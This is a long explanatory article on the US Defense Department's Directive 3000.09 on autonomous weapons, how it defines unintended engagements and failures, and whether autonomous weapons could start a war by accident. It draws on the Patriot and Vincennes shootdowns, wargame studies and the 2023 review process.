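# Unintended engagements: US Directive 3000.09 and the risk of autonomous weapons starting a conflict by accident

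## The 2012 directive and what it means by an unintended engagement

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the United States military's policy on autonomy in weapons, such as missiles, drones and defensive guns that can find, choose or attack targets with some independence from their operators. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version on November 21, 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. The directive applies only within the department, but throughout it, including the military services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. It covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it.

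The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) opens with the aim to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to "unintended engagements". An unintended engagement is, roughly, the use of force against people or things that its users did not mean to hit. If such an accident hit a rival power's warship or aircraft, it could start a fight that neither government wanted, which is why the directive became part of the argument about accidental war.

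The drafters did not aim to keep autonomy out of the arsenal. That summer the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's committee of outside advisers, had urged the department to use autonomy "more aggressively", as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out the week after Carter signed the directive. Paul Scharre, who led the group that wrote it, described it in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* as a process for thinking through and reviewing autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve some of them before development and again before fielding. The general standard is looser and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials and world leaders often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop, but no such rule exists, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous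 Weapon Systems*.

### The accidents behind the worry

The 2012 directive mentions no past accidents, so its text doesn't show which ones influenced it. But Scharre later wrote, in the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), that the Army's experience with its Patriot air defense system was "vital for understanding the role of humans and automation in lethal systems". Patriot had failed in two quite different ways within two weeks.

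The first shootdown happened over Kuwait before dawn on March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, when a Patriot battery fired on a Royal Air Force Tornado descending toward its base. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, and its screen showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery sent the jet an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Both airmen died.

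The British board of inquiry found several causes, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's software used criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and these were so broad that a jet coming in to land could match them. The Army had trained its crews to react fast and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, which left the crew with a poor view of the wider airspace, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the airmen didn't know about. The board also blamed "autonomous" operation of the battery, by which it meant that the battery was cut off from headquarters, not machine autonomy. Had the soldiers held fire, the board thought, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew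 had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, describes the second shootdown, at the start of April. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a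 reprimand for the officer, which Hawley thought unwarranted, but a Central Command spokeswoman quoted by Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed both cases and a third, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. Its task force judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles, but found that the IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited little besides a heavy missile attack. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

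In the older case, the crew misread accurate sensor data. On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's radar picked up the airliner at 06:47 GMT, and the ship fired its missiles at 06:54. Captain Will Rogers knew of a possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds before deciding to fire. In that time, one sailor matched the airliner with an identification signal that probably came from a military aircraft on the ground in Iran, and reported an F-14 fighter. Another reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, but the ship's recordings show it climbing the whole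 way.

The investigators concluded that the crew sincerely believed the aircraft was hostile, and that stress and "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious bending of data to fit an expected attack, may have played a major role. The ship's Aegis combat system "functioned as designed", they wrote, and a captain relying on its data alone might not have fired. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, puts more of the blame on the system's design. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, the contractor, had pushed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitude readings during combat. The design explanation seems at least as good as the psychological one. It gets some support from Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who defended Rogers's decision but still recommended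 that the Navy look into adding such an indicator.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The 2012 directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" from an operator. Selecting a target means determining that it is to be engaged, so the category depends on whether a person or the weapon makes that determination. Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, are an example. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists them among systems militaries have fielded for decades, along with Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx gun that defends ships.

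A human-supervised autonomous weapon also chooses its targets, but its operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot fits this definition in automatic mode, where it fires unless someone halts it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. Patriot fits this definition in semi-automatic mode, where it will not fire until an operator authorizes the shot. The same system can therefore change category when its mode changes, and in the F/A-18 case the officer giving the order either did not know or did not remember which mode it was in.

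Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can also depend on how crews use it rather than on its hardware. The directive counted "fire and forget" missiles, which lock on to a target after launch, as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the chosen target when it turns on. This relies on an uncertain prediction about what else will be in the sky. It can be impossible for outsiders to tell which category a weapon belongs to. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Kargu-2 drone, which some analysts believe hunted retreating forces in Libya without a data link to any operator. Its maker disputes that it was fully autonomous.

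### The two definitions

The glossary defines an unintended engagement as the use of force "resulting in damage to persons or objects that human operators ..." to be targets of US military operations. The definition includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

The test is what the operator intended, regardless of whether the target was lawful, whether the machine worked, or how anybody else understood the event. (The 2012 wording mentions the commander's intent only for collateral damage; the 2023 version includes commanders alongside operators throughout the definition.) The definition also requires damage. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* recounts how, in December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet misidentified as a Houthi missile; both aviators ejected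 safely. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also mentions a near miss. Under the directive's wording, only the shootdown is an unintended engagement, although there may be as much to learn from the near miss.

The directive defines "failure" much more broadly than ordinary speech does, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, problems in how people and machines interact, malfunctions, lost communications and coding mistakes. They also include enemy actions such as hacking, tampering with the supply chain, jamming (drowning out a signal), spoofing (faking one) and using decoys, as well as "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list is open-ended. Under this definition, a radar fooled by a good decoy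 has failed, though an engineer might disagree. The broad definition seems right, since a developer who could blame the enemy or the operator would have little reason to design against enemy action or human error.

### Four test cases

The Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18 was an unintended engagement on any reading, because the officer who set off the shot did not mean to fire and nobody meant to hit an aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did mean to destroy the object on their screen, but they were wrong about what it was. Their shot therefore counts as unintended only if "intend" refers to the kind of target they thought they were firing at, rather than to that particular object. This must be the correct reading, because otherwise a definition written for this sort of accident would miss one of the best-known examples.

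The same question is harder to answer for the Vincennes. Rogers deliberately fired at that aircraft, and the men around him took it for a fighter. The reading that counts the Tornado as an unintended engagement also counts the airliner, because no one aboard the Vincennes meant to attack a passenger flight. But it is doubtful whether there was a "failure", which the directive treats as something that happens to the system, because the Aegis data were accurate. To find a failure, one has to count the crew and their displays as part of the system, or rely on "human error" and "human-machine interaction failures" in the directive's list of causes. Both arguments are reasonable, but a lawyer could dispute them, starting with the official finding that the Aegis functioned as designed.

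If an enemy hacked an American weapon and made it fire on a fishing boat, the incident would fit the words of both definitions, because no American operator chose the boat and cyber attack is on the list of causes. It would still be odd to call an enemy's use of a stolen weapon an American engagement, and the drafters evidently saw hijacking as a separate danger. They repeatedly list "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" alongside unintended engagements. The enclosures mostly shorten this to "loss of control of the system", which could also describe a weapon that nobody has hijacked but that its own crew cannot stop. The glossary defines neither version. The directive covers the hacked weapon either way, and "loss of control" also covers a weapon that an enemy has seized but not yet fired.

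The last case matters most for accidental war. A US weapon destroys the radar station its operator selected and damages nothing else. The attacked government believes that only a country about to launch a full attack would destroy that radar, so it strikes first. Under the directive, this case involves neither an unintended engagement nor a failure, even though the directive defines failure broadly.

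Researchers who study conflict distinguish between accidental and inadvertent escalation. Accidental escalation is when a conflict starts or worsens because of an act that nobody with authority intended, such as a misfire. Inadvertent escalation is when a conflict worsens because one side deliberately does something without knowing that it crosses a line that matters to the other. Preventing unintended engagements helps prevent accidental escalation by removing the misfire. It does not prevent inadvertent escalation like the radar station case, where a more accurate weapon would only have hit the station more reliably.

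An unintended engagement can look deliberate to the other side, which cannot see intentions. Iran accused the United States of shooting down Flight 655 on purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported when the American findings came out. Washington denied it, apologized and offered compensation, and no wider war followed. The Patriot accidents killed allies and fellow Americans, so they could hardly have started a war. Neither case escalated, but both show that unintended engagements can happen. *Machine Failing* warns that an accident at sea could be among the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

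### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or unexploded ordnance. These exclusions may be sensible for a policy about weapons that pick targets, but several of the excluded items can start a fight. A mine did so in the same waters where the Vincennes sailed. In April 1988, after the frigate Samuel B. Roberts struck an Iranian mine, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in retaliation, and the naval fighting that day sank or badly damaged three Iranian vessels. Department of Defense investigators counted Iran's use of fighters in that battle among the reasons Rogers took the airliner for a threat eleven weeks later.

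The word "escalation" does not appear anywhere in the 2012 directive, including its enclosures and glossary. The closest language is a requirement that testing meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". A reviewer who thought a misfire near a rival's fleet might start a war could count the war among those consequences and demand more testing, but the wording does not require this.

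## 2013 to 2022: from weapon failure to accidental war

Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, was among the first to connect autonomous weapons to escalation. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016), by then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, quoted the directive's definition of an unintended engagement and listed three possible results: friendly fire, civilian deaths and "unintended escalation in a crisis". Most writing on autonomous weapons at the time dealt with law and ethics. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, complained that scholars had largely failed to ask how the weapons might change a confrontation between states. A handful of people tried to answer that question over the next few years.

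### The same fault in four weapons

Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars. He assumes all four have the same seeker and the same fault, so each can mistake friendly or civilian equipment for an enemy radar.

A HARM, an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar, flies for about four and a half minutes. A faulty one can hit only what its seeker detects in that time, and the crew can stop firing them. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, and its operators may not be able to call it back. But it destroys itself when it attacks, so each Harpy can hit at most one wrong target. A reusable drone that needs its operator's approval before every shot is about as safe as the HARM. One that fires without approval could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of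 missiles.

The last drone's seeker is no worse than the HARM's, but the drone has a higher damage potential, Scharre's term for how much harm a weapon can do before a person steps in.

The drone could also start a war by accident. A Harpy can't return, so nobody launches one without having decided to use force. But commanders can send a drone on patrol in a crisis, before anyone has decided to fight, and if it is fully autonomous, they may have left that decision to its software. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar, which would be a legitimate target in wartime, and destroy it when its commander didn't want a war. That would be an unintended engagement under the directive, even though the seeker worked properly.

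### A hundred weapons with one fault

Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre contrasts this with people, who vary. One crew can make a terrible mistake, but thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same one.

Suppose a military deploys a hundred autonomous weapons in a crisis, and each has a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target. On average there will be one wrong engagement. If the weapons fail independently, the chance of exactly k wrong engagements is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100−k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k weapons out of a hundred. The chance of no accident is then 37%, the chance of four or more is about 2%, and the chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million.

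Now suppose that a single shared fault accounts for all of the risk. The average is still one mistaken attack, but 99 times out of 100 nothing happens, and the other time all hundred weapons attack wrong targets. A hundred mistaken attacks at once would look like the start of a war to a rival that might have accepted an apology for one.

The fleet with the shared fault would also have the better safety record for a long time, because it has an accident in 1% of crises, against 63% for the fleet whose weapons fail independently. Real fleets fall somewhere in between, since a shared flaw does harm only in the weapons that encounter its trigger. But if even a tenth of each weapon's risk comes from a fault that makes them all fail together, the chance of a hundred wrong engagements at once is still about one in a thousand.

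Commanders have their own reasons to avoid such weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) writes that "militaries want their systems to work", and a system with large safety flaws doesn't work. He is writing mainly about nuclear forces, but the point applies to conventional weapons too. *AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy, found that common fears about military AI often ignore the larger process in which armed forces use a weapon. It judged that the problems people commonly fear pose a low risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire.

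This works well for faults that show up in testing, but less well for rare ones, because people judge small probabilities badly. Scharre imagines officials learning that a weapon has a one-in-10,000 chance of hitting its own side, which sounds safe. If the weapon encounters friendly forces millions of times in a campaign, as Patriot batteries could have in 2003, it could cause hundreds of friendly-fire incidents. Experts can also disagree widely about the probability. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, NASA's engineers put the odds of losing a shuttle at around one in 100, and its managers at around one in 100,000.

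A determined military can greatly reduce accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict certification program called SUBSAFE. By 2003 it had lost only one more, which was not certified. Scharre doubts that many services in many countries could do the same for every autonomous weapon, and he is probably right, because the submarine force is small and unusually disciplined.

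### When opposing systems meet

Testing helps least when one side's machines meet the other's. Scharre draws here on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in systems that have too many interacting parts for anyone to foresee every combination, and whose parts are so closely linked that one failure sets off the next before people can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the opening chain of failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. In war, an enemy would also be trying to deceive the operators.

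Scharre's other example is the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. Investigators and researchers still disagreed about the causes when he wrote, but automated trading at least made the fall worse. Exchanges can halt trading when prices drop too fast, but no one has similar authority over two countries' weapons, and neither country will show the other its algorithms.

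The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer took this further in 2017. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* imagines two swarms of armed drones close together in a severe political crisis. Each side fears that its swarm will be destroyed if it waits for a human decision, so each lets its software respond to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. Then one swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and opens fire, and the other swarm, now under real attack, fires back. Neither military could have rehearsed this interaction, because each would have needed the other's swarm to do it.

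Altmann and Sauer cite a 2011 case in which two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other on Amazon until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers stepped in. The case proves that simple programs can escalate by reacting to each other, but it isn't evidence of how often weapons would do so. A designer can forbid a drone to fire first, or allow it only to evade, and a swarm that keeps firing runs out of ammunition. The disagreement is over whether militaries would accept such limits. Altmann and Sauer expect the pressure for speed to outweigh them. They also accept that this kind of spiral would not occur if only one side had the weapons.

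The directive nominally covers the swarm case, since its definition of failure includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield. But Pentagon reviewers can examine only the American side of the interaction.

### Speed and the time to stop

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches. Altmann and Sauer note that people had time to double-check such alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. They argue that militaries give up this time when they let weapons act at machine speed.

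I think the best reason to doubt that a "flash war" would unfold like a flash crash is that states absorb accidents fairly well. The United States and Iran did not go to full-scale war over Flight 655. Even if drones started shooting at each other and the clash lasted only four seconds, both governments would still have days to decide whether to continue the fight.

Horowitz's argument about speed avoids this objection because it depends on what leaders fear. His article *When Speed Kills* (2019) focuses on two features of autonomous weapons, faster operations and less human control, as GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* explains. In remarks that appear in NTI's *Risky Business*, he warned that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker defeat as well as a quicker victory. His 2026 article applies the fear of quick defeat to nuclear policy. Leaders who think they could lose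 before they have time to decide may let local commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

This can happen without any weapon malfunctioning. Altmann and Sauer also argue that cheap swarms would tempt states to strike first, because swarms spare the attacker's soldiers and are hard to defend against. That wouldn't require a malfunction either. A directive about unintended engagements can do little about these two problems.

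Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt his own worry. Leaders dislike limiting their own options, war plans already allow for losing a conventional battle, and software that detects a launch sooner could give people more time to think. He finds too little evidence to settle the question, but predicts that states confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will take fewer risks with AI.

### What the wargames found

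Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The scenario put a dominant China against the United States, Japan and South Korea, all with autonomous systems. The systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve. This is worrying because a government might loosen control over its weapons just when a mistake would be most dangerous.

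Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong recalls that the conflict in the game escalated until people died, and that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The game can reveal possibilities, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the same players would have escalated less with ordinary weapons.

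In the wargames behind *Wargame of Drones* (2022), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg compared groups that lost a remotely piloted drone to enemy fire with groups that lost a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less. This is consistent with what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, which he described as disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

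This is decent evidence that losing a machine is less provocative than losing a crew. That is reassuring if a drone strays and gets shot down, or if two swarms destroy only each other. It is not reassuring if a faulty machine sinks a ship with sailors aboard, which is the accident most likely to start a war.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, ran a randomized experiment in 2023. Its report, *Algorithmic Stability*, describes two tabletop exercises in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear rival. Only one group knew how far the rival had built AI into its military and government. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60% of the players in each group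 combined different kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

CSIS treats this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but a sample of 29 people is too small to support that conclusion because it could easily miss a real difference. The organizers also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so the exercise could not have produced a runaway exchange between two sides. They varied what players knew about the rival's AI, but did not test whether leaders would hold back if the other side blamed an attack on a malfunction. Still, CSIS fairly criticizes earlier work for relying mostly on literature reviews, invented scenarios and illustrative games.

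### The idea reaches Geneva

States began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. After three annual meetings of experts, the talks moved to a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2017. By then, 19 governments wanted a ban.

The United States brought the directive's approach to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It explained its policy in a 2017 working paper on autonomy in weapon systems. In 2018 it argued in one paper that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties, and in another, on how people and machines work together, that machines should help carry out what commanders and operators intend. To that end, it recommended practical steps against unintended engagements, along with training and clear controls.

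In 2019 the GGE agreed on 11 guiding principles, none of which mentions escalation. The first is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies in full. Another is that risks should be assessed and mitigated throughout a weapon's design, development, testing and deployment. Under a separate principle, states should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, as well as the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining the weapons.

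The GGE's 2019 report puts civilian casualties first, as a risk that states must consider. It then lists other risks to consider as appropriate: unintended engagements, loss of control of the system, proliferation, and acquisition by terrorists. The first two appear together throughout the 2012 directive. The list is open-ended, but it does not mention accidental war.

The report's suggested remedies also appear in the directive: rigorous testing, legal reviews, controls that people can readily understand, training, doctrine and procedures, and rules of engagement that limit a weapon's use. The remedies omit two of the directive's stronger measures, which are approval by senior officials and the requirement that a weapon finish an engagement within the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator before continuing. The second omission matters because that requirement does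 more than anything else in the directive to limit the runaway drone in Scharre's comparison.

The emphasis on civilians arises because the CCW is part of the laws of war, which regulate individual attacks. These laws forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and they apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. A lawyer can assess any weapon against these rules. But a warship is a lawful target in wartime, so a misfire that sinks one and starts a larger war may harm no civilians in the attack itself. The risk of escalation depends on which two countries are involved, how tense relations are and what each believes about the other. These factors are hard to write into rules that more than a hundred states must adopt by consensus.

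Altmann and Sauer argued in 2017 that a code of conduct built on humanitarian law and national weapons reviews would do nothing for strategic stability. They considered a deal among the leading military powers to keep swarms apart and rule out autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons, but thought no capable state would give up so much. They preferred a ban on autonomous weapons, which would deal with the legal, ethical and strategic problems together. In *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), Sauer still held that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed the military benefits.

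Horowitz has since proposed a more modest measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which gave the American and Soviet navies rules for avoiding collisions and a regular forum for discussing incidents. The new agreement would give rivals a place to share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. This might help a country that is fired on by accident believe that the attack was unintended, though it would not prevent the accident.

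## The 2023 directive and how a weapon passes review

Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved a new version of Directive 3000.09 on January 25, 2023. The department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and the 2012 text had just reached that age. Horowitz, who by then ran the Pentagon office that rewrote it, called the new version "not a major policy change" in remarks that Breaking Defense reported. The core policy did stay the same, since top officials must still approve certain autonomous weapons twice, but several definitions and the list of weapons that can skip the review changed.

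Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a 20-kilometer square for several hours, recognizes enemy armored vehicles with a camera and trained software, and attacks them without a person approving each attack. Engineers can build a prototype and experiment with it freely because, as Horowitz has pointed out, the directive does not regulate research. The review procedure starts when the Army wants to turn the prototype into a weapon it can field.

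### Does the drone need senior review?

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
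4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

Weapons in the second and third groups may pick only equipment as targets, not people.

The drone fits none of these. It is autonomous because it attacks any enemy tank it finds. The Army might argue that it is semi-autonomous because an officer selected "the enemy tanks in this valley" before launch, but under the 2023 text's new definition of a "specific target group", a particular formation of tanks counts as one and a particular model of tank does not. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a line-by-line commentary, calls the definition the most significant clarification in the document.

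The definition still leaves some cases unclear. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't specify whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one. If it may, a weapon that behaves much like the imagined drone could count as semi-autonomous.

The Phalanx gun, which defends Navy ships at close range, falls under the second exemption because it protects a crewed ship from incoming weapons and aircraft under an operator's supervision. Sailors normally control it directly, but when more threats are coming in than a person can track, an operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun selects its own targets, as the drone does. Despite the exemption, the gun needs ordinary testing and a legal review, and commanders may not use it for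 other purposes without senior approval.

Horowitz justifies exempting defensive systems by arguing that militaries have used them for decades and existing reviews already keep them safe. Phalanx supports this argument better than Patriot does. A Patriot battery defending a base fits the same exemption, so a new system of the kind that carried out both 2003 shootdowns would not need senior review.

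A service that thinks its weapon is exempt must now document that judgment before formal development and again before fielding. If it isn't sure, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a new body with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group also prepares the papers for the officials who decide.

### Approval before development

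The Army sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. That official, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the drone before formal development, which for a large program begins at a formal decision point called Milestone B. They verify seven things:

1. The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, given how the Army plans to use the drone.
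2. The drone will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.
3. The design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that isn't a target, such as a farmer's tractor.
4. The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, including through protection against tampering and hacking.
5. The Army has plans to test the drone under realistic conditions, to a standard that fits the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.
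6. The Army has plans to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, under which AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.
7. Lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

The 2012 version of the second check mentioned only time, and Scharre reads the 2023 version as ruling out any weapon without limits in both time and geography. The third check is new and addresses the main worry about a weapon that chooses its own targets.

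The sixth may be weaker in practice than it looks. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon projects, including weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### What testing can show

Testing comes next, and the directive requires it for exempt weapons too. Testers must look for unexpected behavior, attack the software as a hacker would, and confirm that engineers can quickly retrain the drone on new data. The research under secretary must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive itself gives no maximum error rate.

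Whatever the threshold is, proving that a weapon meets it takes many trials. Suppose the drone has a chance to attack something it shouldn't in each of 300 independent trials, and never does. If its true rate of wrong engagements is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1% that is about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. A drone that makes a mistake once in 200 trials on average would still complete all 300 without a mistake 22% of the time.

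The number of trials without a mistake needed to show that a drone's error rate is below a given limit is roughly three divided by that limit. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials, or about 47,000 if the drone makes a single mistake. Scharre warned that an error rate of one in 10,000 could still produce hundreds of friendly-fire incidents in a large campaign.

Few programs could afford 30,000 live trials. Simulation can supply them cheaply, but then the result describes the drone's behavior in the simulator.

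Even live trials support these figures only if future encounters come from the same set of situations as the tests. An enemy will look for decoys and camouflage that the testers never used. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can use only the tricks they have thought of. The trials also have to be independent, and flying past the same parked tractor 300 times in the same light is closer to one independent trial than to 300.

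Software updates make this harder. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that militaries have good reason to retrain a model on fresh data from the war, and that even small changes to the data can shift its behavior in ways that are hard to interpret. Strictly speaking, the retrained drone is a new drone with no clean trials. Testing one version can take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms so that review runs alongside development. That would catch design mistakes earlier, but it wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed.

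The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, approves the operational test plans for the largest programs and others the office oversees. The department's 2027 budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If Congress agrees, the office will have far less money for the hardest part of the process.

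### Approval before fielding, and what happens afterwards

The drone then needs a second approval. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the research official's place, and the other two reviewers stay the same. This time they look mostly for results instead of plans:

1. The Army has demonstrated that the drone, its controls and its crews' training allow appropriate human judgment and lawful use.
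2. The protections against failure are in place, along with a system for monitoring changes in the drone's surroundings, data and use.
3. Tests have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behavior.
4. Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand what the drone can and can't do.
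5. Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off.
6. The use of AI will follow the ethical principles.
7. Lawyers have completed the full legal review.

The fourth and fifth checks address the Patriot accidents fairly directly, since the officer in the F/A-18 case didn't realize that "ready" would cause the system to fire.

After fielding the drone, the Army must keep watching for changes that call for more testing. It must get both approvals from the senior officials again if the drone's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially and the change goes beyond what the officials approved. Adding supply trucks to the target list would probably qualify, and so would moving the drone from desert to forest. Routine retraining is harder to classify because the directive doesn't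 define "substantially".

This rule is new, and Scharre considers it especially important. Without it, a military service could easily have gotten a cautious version of a weapon approved and then changed it piece by piece.

### What changed from the 2012 text

The 2023 directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers any use of force "against" unintended persons or objects, while the Department of Defense's 2012 definition covered only force "resulting in damage" to them. A shot at the wrong aircraft now counts even if it misses. This is an improvement, because a miss reveals the same fault as a hit, and a rival whose ship is shot at may fire back even if the first missile misses.

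Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, thinks the change narrows the definition. It worries that the policy no longer covers a weapon that damages civilian infrastructure without aiming at it. A Pentagon official replied that the aim was to broaden the term. The official's argument is stronger, because the organization's quotation stops just before a clause on collateral damage. That clause was kept from the 2012 version and covers harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

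The 2023 directive keeps the long list of causes in its definition of "failure" and adds that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. This is sensible in a war, where a weapon that never fires protects no one. It is less reassuring in a crisis, because the directive doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable. A brigade commander would gladly accept some risks of hitting the wrong vehicle that a president trying to avoid a war might reject.

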